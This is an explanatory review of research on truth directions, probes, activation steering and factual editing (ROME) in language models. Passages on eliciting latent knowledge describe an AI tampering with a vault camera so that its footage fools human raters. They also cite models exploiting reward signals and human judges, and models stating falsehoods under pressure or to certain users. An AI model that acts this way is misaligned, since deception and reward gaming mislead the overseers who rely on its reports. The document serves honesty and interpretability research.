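# Truth directions and factual editing in language models: what they isolate, how reliably, and whether they can guide training

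## What truth directions and factual edits are

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To predict well, it must store a great deal of information about the world, such as the fact that Paris is in France, but the task doesn't require its output to be true. Researchers look for that information inside the model in two lines of work. In the first, they look for a truth direction, which is a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers along which true statements separate from false ones. In the second, called factual editing, they try to find where the model recalls a fact and rewrite it there, so that the model responds as if, say, the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

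If researchers could identify what a model represents as true, they could compare it with the model's output and perhaps train the model until the two agree. A model is truthful when its output is true and honest when its output matches what it represents as true, so a misinformed model can be honest without being truthful.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the full stop is its own token. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

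A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "France" can come to reflect that the sentence is about Paris. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") then processes each token's vector separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The model adds both results to what was there before:

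new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Every layer reads from this running vector and adds to it, so researchers call it the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer.

Attention runs only backwards, so the activation at "Paris" cannot depend on "France", which comes later. Only the activation at the full stop can reflect the whole sentence, which is why Poulis and colleagues use it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also prefer the full stop, because they found that activations at the last word sometimes mainly reflect which word it is. For example, statements ending in "China" cluster together whether or not they are true.

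The model converts the final activation after the last layer into a probability for every possible next token. It gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is in". After the full stop, it predicts how the next sentence will begin, and this output doesn't include a judgment of whether the previous sentence is true. Any such judgment would have to be in the activations.

### Reading an activation and changing it

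A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by taking a weighted sum of its components. Suppose activations had only two components, and a researcher recorded (3, 1) and (2, 2) for two true statements and (1, 3) and (0, 2) for two false ones. The true activations average (2.5, 1.5) and the false ones average (0.5, 2.5). Subtracting the false average from the true average gives (2, −1), which points from false to true and can serve as the truth direction.

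A statement's score is z = 2a − b, where (a, b) is its activation minus the overall average (1.5, 2). The true statements score 4 and 1, and the false ones score −2 and −3. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z) turns these scores into probabilities of being true, which are 0.98, 0.73, 0.12 and 0.05. A new statement with activation (2, 1) would score 2, giving it a probability of 0.88.

Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes use this difference of averages. Poulis and colleagues instead fit the weights by logistic regression, which adjusts them until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses no labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction on which a statement and its negation get opposite values.

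The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. In the toy example, all four pairings of a true with a false statement are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. Adding a false statement that scores 2 puts one of the six pairings in the wrong order and lowers the AUROC to 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but scores the false statements higher. Poulis and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0 in some early layers when they trained a probe on plain sentences about cities and applied it to versions containing "not".

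A high AUROC shows that an activation contains information about truth, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses that information.

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the model's output from FALSE towards TRUE. Copies made a difference at the name of the city, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They then searched for truth directions at the end of the statement.

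Steering means adding a direction to activations while the model runs. In the toy example, adding (2, −1) to the average false activation gives the average true activation. Marks and Tegmark scaled their directions the same way, added them to the activations of false statements, and checked whether the model then labelled those statements TRUE.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). An edit replaces the object. Their locate-then-edit approach uses a form of patching to find the layers where the model recalls the fact, then changes a single MLP matrix there with a method they named rank-one model editing (ROME).

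Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Given the opening "The Eiffel Tower is right across from", the edited model continued with the Vatican. Given an opening about getting to the tower from Berlin, it recommended a train to Rome. Neither opening resembles the sentence that specified the edit. Meng and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the model has acquired the fact and isn't just reciting a new sentence, which they describe as the difference between knowing and saying.

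An edit has to pass three tests. Efficacy is whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt that specified the edit. Generalization is whether it also gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded, as in "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to". Locality, which Meng and colleagues call specificity, is whether the model's answers about other facts stay the same. For example, it should still place the Louvre in Paris.

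An edit can easily pass two of these tests and fail the third. When Meng and colleagues trained GPT-J further on the new statement, the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases on the original prompt and in 96.6% on rewordings. For neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it assigned the old answer the higher probability only 10.3% of the time. All three tests measure the model's outputs, not how it represents the new fact internally.

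### What a truth signal could be tracking

A probe that scores the Paris sentence as true might be tracking truth in the world, which is what the labels record, but it could do so only through the model's belief, because activations carry only what the model has learned. "Belief" here operationally means what a model relies on across contexts, even if its output in one of them differs. If a model's training text ends before an election, its belief about who holds office may be out of date, and a probe that tracks belief should then disagree with the label. When a model's belief is true, it counts as veridical knowledge. Most researchers want to isolate this knowledge, and three other things a probe might track are easy to confuse with it.

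The signal could track how probable the text is. In Marks and Tegmark's sentences about cities, the truth of a statement and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it correlate at 0.85, so a probe for probable text would look like a good truth probe. For the negated city sentences, the correlation is −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, France is still the most probable country, even though it makes the statement false. The negated sentences therefore allowed Marks and Tegmark to distinguish truth from probability.

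It is harder to rule out that a truth direction tracks what people commonly say. Marks and Tegmark state that they do not try to separate true statements from uncontroversial or widely believed ones. The two can blur in one of their test sets, which consists of assorted claims on which human raters agreed. The set labels as true the claim that tomatoes are not actually a vegetable, which is correct in botany but not in cooking. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that claims in this set can be ambiguous or have unclear truth values. A probe would still be counted as correct on the tomato claim if it agreed with the raters.

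Last, the signal could track the opinion of a character in the text. Models learn from novels, arguments and advertisements, and to predict what a medieval astronomer will say next, they need some representation of what he believes, including that the Sun goes round the Earth. Something similar may happen in chat assistants. Marks and Tegmark cite a finding that assistants output more falsehoods when the prompt includes the biography of a less-educated user. The model had the same factual knowledge for every user, so the extra falsehoods had to come from how it represented the conversation.

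On "The city of Paris is in France." all of these candidates agree. Only awkward sentences can tell them apart.

### Statements read and answers written

The sentences discussed so far are mostly ones a model reads. Whether a model's own answer to a question is correct is a separate property. Marks and Tegmark deliberately exclude it, so under their definition "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. They also exclude compliance, as when a user asks for a wrong answer and the model places Paris in Egypt. Poulis and colleagues make the same distinction between input-truth and output-truth, and point to a parallel body of work on directions that capture whether a model's own outputs are correct.

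There is good reason to expect truth directions to behave differently on statements a model reads and answers it writes. When a model writes an answer, its activations may also reflect the model's confidence, the user's request, and the kind of answer training has rewarded. Any of these could correlate with correctness without representing whether the answer is correct. This matters for training because training acts on what a model writes, while much of the evidence for truth directions comes from statements that models read.

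### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a problem that provided much of the motivation for this work. In its example, a vault guards a diamond, and an AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. The system then carries out a sequence whose predicted footage people would approve of. Some sequences tamper with the camera so that the footage looks fine even though the diamond is gone. To predict that footage correctly, the model must contain, in some form, the information that the camera no longer shows the room, but the people rating the footage never get that information.

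A possible remedy is to add a "reporter", a component that answers questions, and train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator answers from the model's internal representation of the vault. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the person would be fooled, and those are the cases the reporter is needed for. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

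The same difficulty arises with language models. Burns and colleagues note that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, and that a model trained to write text people rate highly may output errors that the raters cannot detect. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models learned to exploit reward signals that people had designed, and even human judges.

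A probe is in effect a very small reporter, so it has the same problem. People can label only the statements they can judge, and a direction that fits those labels may track what people would say is true rather than what is true.

Christiano and colleagues define knowledge only informally, by listing signs of a clear case. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the fact in question, and that this correlation is part of why the model performs well. Probing can provide evidence of the correlation, but testing its role in performance requires interventions such as patching, steering or editing. They also limit themselves to "narrow" questions, which people already understand and which have an unambiguous answer, like whether the diamond is still in the room. Sentences about which country a city is in are about as narrow as questions get, so failure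 on them would be a bad sign, but success proves little about harder cases.

### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about how much truth probes and factual edits isolate. Some think that large enough models represent truth along a direction and use it, while others think probes find something that only accompanies truth in the test sentences, such as probability or common opinion. On editing, Meng and colleagues hold that facts are stored in identifiable places and can be rewritten there. Critics reply that an edit changes the model's answer but not its underlying knowledge. The LessWrong post *but is it really in rome* raises this doubt about ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method.

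These views lead to different predictions about whether one direction works for every kind of statement, how the signal behaves when a model outputs a statement it does not treat as true, and whether a probe will classify as true a fact that researchers have edited or trained into the model. They also bear on whether to train with such a signal, since training could make the model more honest or just teach it to produce activations that score well.

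## The view that models represent truth along a direction

Marks and Tegmark claim that language models represent truth along a direction, and they limit this claim to large models and simple, unambiguous statements of fact. Within those limits, they expect the direction to hold across topics, so one found with sentences about cities should also separate true sentences about Spanish vocabulary from false ones.

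### Why a model would keep track of truth

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that a model trained only to predict text still benefits from representing whether statements are true. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is fairly likely to add that this is an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets. A model that represents which statement is false will therefore predict the next words better.

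Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model with that information still outputs falsehoods partly because it writes one token at a time and can't take any back. "Smallest" is a plausible word after "Pluto is the", because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin "Pluto is the smallest". The March 2023 version of GPT-4 completed the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is false. A model could detect such an error once the sentence is finished, when it is too late to avoid it.

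To look for this information, they collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including chemical elements, animals and companies. They trained a classifier on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B at the best layers. An identical classifier trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller model, got 54%, so wording and topic alone weren't enough to tell true sentences from false ones. At the same layer of OPT-6.7b, accuracy was 81% on cities but 61% on animals. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so its success shows that the activations contain information about truth but not that the information lies along a direction.

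### A direction found without labels

Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on truth obeying logical rules that few other features of a text should obey. For example, if the answer to a question is "yes", it can't also be "no".

In this method, the researcher writes out a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", to form a contrast pair. The researcher then runs the model on both versions and records its activation at the last token of each.

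These activations differ both in whether the statement is true and in whether it ends in "Yes" or "No", and the second difference is much easier to find. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the two groups separately, subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. The activations then no longer cluster by last word.

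Next comes a linear probe, which converts each normalised activation into a probability that the version is true. Call these probabilities p(yes) and p(no). The search adjusts the probe's weights to make the sum of two losses as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. Both losses are necessary, since a probe that gives 0.5 to everything has a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of 0.25, while one that gives 0 to everything has a confidence loss of 0 and a consistency loss of 1. The method answers a question by averaging p(yes) and 1 − p(no). Here the average is 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

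Neither loss determines which end of the direction is "true", because a probe that reversed every answer would do about as well. Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to identify the "true" end without labels, using statements joined by "and".

They tested contrast-consistent search on six models and ten datasets, which covered tasks such as classifying the sentiment of reviews, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. One model had been trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for zero-shot prompting, or 67.2% after correcting for models' bias towards one of the two answers. Logistic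 regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the unsupervised search left much of the available information unused. The search was less sensitive than zero-shot prompting to how the question was phrased, with a standard deviation in accuracy across prompts of 3.2 points rather than 6.1.

A more interesting result for this view came from misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the errors. Most models barely reacted, but in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, prompting accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the direction found by contrast-consistent search went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may not have been imitating falsehoods, however, because a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

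Directions also transferred between tasks. A probe fitted to Amazon reviews, where the question is whether a review is positive, averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes fitted to each dataset separately. Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that models represent truth in a way that doesn't depend on the task.

The evidence is weakest for models that simply predict text from left to right, the kind in use today. GPT-J was the only one of the six models of this kind, and contrast-consistent search was 61.7% accurate on it, against 56.0% for corrected prompting. The result of the search can also depend on its random starting point, so Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) removed this dependence by rewriting the search as an equation with an exact solution,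 and accuracy was similar. A deeper objection, which critics later proved, is that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency loss, so a low loss doesn't identify the feature as truth.

### One direction across topics

Marks and Tegmark instead built labeled datasets, each containing sentences that differ in little besides their truth. Each of the main datasets follows one template, such as "The city of … is in …", "The Spanish word … means …" or "… is larger than …". Other datasets negate these sentences with "not", replace "larger" with "smaller", or join two city sentences with "and" or "or". The datasets differ greatly from one another, so a direction that works on several of them is unlikely to depend on a particular wording.

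Marks and Tegmark added three messier test sets from earlier work, including Azaria and Mitchell's sentences about companies, and a dataset called "likely" with no facts in it. "Likely" consists of 10,000 pieces of text that end in either LLaMA-13B's most probable next token or its 100th most probable. It is a useful control because a probe trained on it learns to recognise probable text.

In the patching experiment with Chicago and Toronto, activations mattered in three places. Those at the city's name probably encode which city it is. Those at the end of the prompt already contain the answer, since converting them directly into token probabilities ranks words like "true" and "TRUE" highest. So Marks and Tegmark used activations from the end of the statement, where the model has read the whole claim but hasn't yet reached the point of answering. In LLaMA-2-13B, they took them from the full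 stop at layer 15.

They first plotted these activations along the two directions of greatest variation, found by principal component analysis, which uses no labels. True and false statements separated clearly within each of the template datasets, but not always in the same direction. In LLaMA-2-13B, "larger" and "smaller" sentences separated in opposite directions, while in the 70B version they separated along a common direction. A similar change took place across the layers of the 13B model, where city sentences and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles in later ones, and along a shared direction later still.

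Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models and early layers represent superficial features, such as how closely two words are associated. Close association correlates with truth in sentences like "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in negated sentences like "Paris is not in France". They suggest that larger models also represent a more abstract feature that correlates with truth in both kinds of sentence. If so, training a probe on sentences together with their negations should cancel out the association and leave the abstract feature. Probes trained this way did generalise better.

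The best evidence for a shared direction is that probes transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller" counterparts correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish vocabulary sentences, whether they were fitted by logistic regression, contrast-consistent search or the difference of averages. The two datasets share almost no words, and knowing which number is larger requires different information from knowing what "nariz" means. Probes trained on the "likely" dataset did worse than chance where true sentences were improbable, so probability can't explain the transfer. There is a separate dispute over whether negated statements fit on the same line or need a second dimension.

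### Why the best classifier may be a poor truth direction

In symbols, with μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the average true and false activations, a mass-mean probe is:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x is true) = σ(θ · x)

Here θ · x is the weighted sum and σ is the logistic function. Logistic regression only optimizes how well its weights separate true statements from false ones, so they may not point along the direction in which the model represents truth.

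Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to the activation of a true statement and subtracts it from the activation of a false one. The model also represents the statement's formality, f, along the direction (1, 1), and f takes the values −2, 0 and 2 equally often for true and false statements. A true statement then has the activation (1 + f, f), and a false one has (−1 + f, f).

The difference of averages is (2, 0), which is exactly the truth direction, but it makes a mediocre classifier because the first component mixes truth with formality. That component is −1, 1 or 3 for true statements and −3, −1 or 1 for false ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.78 if ties count half. Subtracting the second component from the first removes formality and leaves 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Logistic regression therefore learns the direction (1, −1), which classifies perfectly.

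For steering, (1, 0) is a better direction than (1, −1), the reverse of their ranking as classifiers. Adding (2, 0) to a false statement's activation gives the activation of a true statement with the same formality. Adding (1, −1) raises the classifier's score just as much, but it also makes the sentence less formal, because (1, −1) is twice (1, 0) minus (1, 1). A real model represents many features, and a classifier's direction may include corrections for many of them. Adding that direction to an activation would change all the features it corrects for.

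A correction can recover the classifier's advantage when the test data resemble the training data. Marks and Tegmark replace θ · x with θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is a matrix describing how activations vary among true statements and among false ones. With unlimited data and the same variation in both groups, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ. Researchers can then use Σ⁻¹θ to classify statements and θ to steer the model.

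### Does the model use the direction?

For their steering test, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 two sentences about Spanish vocabulary, each labelled true or false, then a third followed by "This statement is:". They added a direction to the activations at the end of the third sentence if the sentence was false and subtracted the direction if the sentence was true. None of the directions they tested came from sentences about Spanish vocabulary.

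They measured D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, and expressed the effect as a share of the normal gap between true and false statements:

effect = (D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, steering that raises D to 0.42 for a false statement has an effect of (0.42 + 0.6)/(0.6 + 0.6), or 0.85. An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. For the opposite change, from true to false, the formula swaps the two groups.

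The table gives the effects on LLaMA-2-13B. In each cell, the first number is for turning false statements true and the second for turning true statements false.

| Sentences used to find the direction | Mass-mean | Logistic regression | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.19 | – |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.73 |
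| "Larger" | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 0.27 | – |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.05 / 0.08 | – |

The mass-mean direction found from statements about cities and their negations made the model treat almost any Spanish sentence as having the opposite truth value. The logistic regression direction had about half that effect or less. Both kinds of probe classified Spanish sentences about equally well, so accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer either direction. The difference was smaller in the 70B model, where the effects were 0.61 and 1.00 for logistic regression and 0.81 and 0.95 for the mass-mean direction.

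The last row is a problem for this view. A direction taken from merely likely text, with no facts in it, was nearly as good at turning false statements true as the direction from city sentences. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish sentences, so pushing an activation towards "probable" may be enough to get the label TRUE. They leave open why a direction that classifies truth badly steers so well. Until someone explains this, the full 0.85 and 0.97 shouldn't count as evidence about truth. The city direction beats the likely-text direction by only 0.15 for turning false statements true and 0.43 for turning true ones false. The negated Spanish sentences would make a better test, because truth and probability correlate at −0.89 there and the two explanations predict opposite effects.

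Later work supports the general point that the best directions for classifying and for steering tend to differ. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between a classifier like the one above and the difference of averages, on recent Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They compared the directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally, so that no direction could appear better just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was either the difference of averages itself or closer to it than the best classifier was. Half of those combinations concerned sentiment, so the split isn't limited to truth. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found the same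 split in Llama-3.1-8B for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, but the reverse for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found the effect on labels in models other than LLaMA-2. Steering along truth directions flipped a model's true-or-false label in almost all cases, except in Qwen, where it worked reliably on only some of the data.

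### Steering the answers a model writes

If a model uses a truth direction for more than labelling statements TRUE or FALSE, steering along it should also change the answers the model writes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) had tried this on the original LLaMA models before Marks and Tegmark's work, in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

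They intervened inside attention, which consists of many units called heads that work in parallel and each add their own vector to the residual stream. Li and colleagues had LLaMA-7B read questions paired with true and false answers, and trained a separate linear probe on each head's output. Many heads were no better than chance. The best, in layer 14, allowed a probe to classify 83.3% of the answers correctly. The researchers ranked the heads by accuracy, kept the best 48, and shifted those heads' outputs at every token the model wrote:

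new head output = old head output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the truth direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it (not the logistic function), and α sets the strength of the shift. They settled on an α of 15, which moved each chosen head's output by 15 standard deviations, a very large shift.

Li and colleagues also compared steering directions. Without steering, 31.6% of LLaMA-7B's answers were truthful. A random direction gave 32.3%, contrast-consistent search 34.7%, the probes' own weights 36.3%, and the difference of averages 45.1%. Marks and Tegmark later explained the gap between the last two. The random direction served as a control, showing that disturbing those heads isn't enough to improve the answers.

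The gains were largest in models already trained to follow instructions. Alpaca's combined score, which rewards answers for being both truthful and informative, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Some of the gain in truthfulness came from uninformative answers, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. In Vicuna, also trained to follow instructions, truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Since the combined score is the product of the two rates, the share of informative answers must have fallen from about 93% to 84%. Putting example questions and answers in LLaMA-7B's prompt gave a higher combined score than the intervention, 49.5% to 43.5%, when both used the same small share of TruthfulQA as training data.

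Li and colleagues say that their benchmark covers only one part of truth, the avoidance of common misconceptions. A direction for scepticism or caution could also raise the score, since a cautious writer would reject the answer that many of the questions suggest. However, the same shift slightly improved results on three benchmarks of ordinary knowledge. On Natural Questions, for example, the model ranked the correct answer first in 51.3% of cases, up from 46.6%.

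*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a newer model, Qwen2-7B. Steering the model from one end of a learned correctness direction to the other raised its share of correct TruthfulQA answers by 9.1 percentage points, as measured by a crude count of words shared with known correct and incorrect answers. Random and perpendicular directions had almost no effect. However, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that domain-specific directions steered a Llama model better than a general one did.

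Truthfulness benchmarks like these can't show whether a steered model has become more honest, because a wrong answer may reflect a wrong belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes about a fact, then puts the model under pressure to say something else and checks whether the two answers conflict. This requires stable neutral answers, and those of larger models passed consistency checks more often.

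Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, used this benchmark to study how steering should be spread over a model's layers. They collected pairs of prompts designed to bring out honest and dishonest behaviour, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and took the main direction of these differences at every layer. They then steered all the layers at once, most strongly around the middle:

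strength at layer ℓ ∝ exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2s²)

The strength peaks at layer μ, and s sets how quickly it falls off. With μ = 16 and s = 4, layer 12 gets 61% of the full strength and layer 8 gets 14%.

Góral and colleagues' headline result is that the schedule improved honesty over both no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, though their conclusion gives five of seven for the comparison with single-layer steering. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 20.8 to 38.0. In Qwen-2.5-7B, single-layer steering lowered the score from 27.0 to 24.4, while the schedule raised it to 33.9. Mistral-7B was the exception, because single-layer steering raised its score from 18.9 to 40.7 and the schedule raised it only to 32.9. Góral and colleagues tuned their settings on a quarter of the benchmark and reported averages over all of it, including that quarter, which probably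 inflates the steered scores slightly.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering also works on a larger model, with three methods raising Llama-3.3-70B's share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest on questions about known facts or facts given in the prompt.

These results fit the idea that a model under pressure still has its original answer available and that a fairly simple intervention can recover it. They are weaker evidence that models represent truth along a direction. Góral and colleagues derived their directions from honest and dishonest behaviour, so steering may work much like an instruction to be honest. A model could represent that instruction along a direction and still use a more complicated computation to determine whether each statement is true.

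### How a truth direction could arise

Keeping track of truth may help a model predict text, but that doesn't explain why the model would represent truth as a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a transformer small enough to follow the whole process by which such a direction forms. They start from what they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat.

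They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles whose events annotators had labelled as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is only indirect support, because the labels record whether an event took place, so an article that correctly reports that a meeting did not happen can contain an event labelled false.

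The small model trains on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. For example, "Paris" might follow "The capital of France", and "British" might follow "Churchill's nationality". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. The wording contains no cues, so the model can determine whether a sequence is reliable only by comparing the first attribute with what it has memorised.

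A model that makes this comparison predicts the second attribute better. Without it, the best the model can do is always give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ. With it, the model can be nearly certain after a correct first attribute and spread its guesses evenly after a wrong one. When there are many possible attributes, the average saving in prediction error is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

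This comes to 1 bit per sequence when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are, so tracking truth is most useful when falsehoods are common.

In the simplest version, which has one layer and fixed attention, Ravfogel and colleagues could read the mechanism from the trained weights. The layer turns each subject into its memorised attribute minus the subject itself, and each attribute into its subject minus the attribute itself. It then adds the results together. For a true and a false pairing this gives, in idealised form:

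France, Paris: (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

France, British: (Paris − France) + (Churchill − British) ≠ 0

The real weights don't cancel perfectly, but the sum is always shorter when the attribute is correct.

Before normalisation, activations for true sequences lie near the centre and those for false sequences lie around them, so no flat boundary can separate the two, as Ravfogel and colleagues prove for this model. The model then divides each activation by its length, and ordinary transformers also normalise their activations. True sequences have activations of smaller length, so the division leaves the parts shared by every sequence larger in true sequences than in false ones, and a linear probe can pick up the difference. Normalisation also makes the model's prediction of the second attribute more confident after a correct first one, so the model itself uses the signal that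 the probe detects.

They then trained a one-layer model in which all the weights could change, with 512 subjects and 99% true sequences. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training examples, and then predicted the correct second attribute even when the first had been wrong. A linear separation between true and false sequences appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches (around a million examples). At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute on false sequences. The separation appeared later when false sequences were rarer, and in this version it never appeared when there were none. Small but otherwise ordinary transformers trained on paired English sentences about facts such as where a person works went through the same two stages.

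A large pretrained model is far more complicated, and Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim that it uses the same mechanism. They did check two predictions on Llama-3-8B. The correct final word of a factual sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the average true activation minus the average false activation at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. Both results fit a model that represents how reliable the preceding text is and adjusts its predictions accordingly.

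That would be a plausible origin for Marks and Tegmark's direction, but it also limits what the direction can represent. In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in the training data, and the model has no other information about the facts. If most of the training text repeated the same mistake about Churchill, training would produce an equally clean direction with the mistake on the true side.

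## The view that truth probes find something else

The main critics of truth probes object that a probe can separate true sentences from false ones by picking up any feature that happens to correlate with truth in a particular dataset, and that researchers have few ways of ruling this out. They don't claim that language models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a model trained only to predict text may well track truth as a means to that end, just as humans were selected for reproduction and still track truth in some domains.

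### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA-30B, a larger model, and again tested it on topics left out of its training. Across three late layers, it correctly classified 81–83% of sentences about scientific facts and 72–77% of those about companies. They then negated some test sentences, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The original datasets contained few negated sentences.

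Accuracy on the negated facts was 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. A classifier that ignored "not" would give each negated sentence the same score as the original and get about 18% right, so this one mostly ignored it. On negated sentences about companies, accuracy was 43–56%.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried training the classifier on all the original datasets, including the un-negated versions of the test facts, plus 550 labelled negations of sentences about companies. The classifier's accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%. This training should have been more than enough if the classifier had been detecting the model's judgment of each sentence. They conclude that it had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in sentences without negation.

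This result is stronger evidence against those classifiers than against truth directions. The classifiers were small neural networks, not linear probes, and Levinstein and Herrmann fitted them only to layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, though the choice of layer can matter a great deal. Marks and Tegmark's linear probes, trained on statements together with their opposites, did generalize to new topics. So failure on statements containing "not" is avoidable, as Levinstein and Herrmann expected.

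They also raised a more general problem, which better training on negations doesn't solve. A probe might respond to whether a sentence is commonly believed, accepted by scientists, socially acceptable to assert, or true and easy to check online. In the datasets that researchers use, all of these coincide with truth, or nearly so. Telling them apart from truth requires sentences on which they differ, but every sentence also needs a label that nobody would dispute. That excludes "France is hexagonal" and any claim about whether a higher minimum wage causes unemployment. The need for reliable labels therefore rules out many of the sentences that could distinguish truth from consensus.

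### What it takes to read a belief

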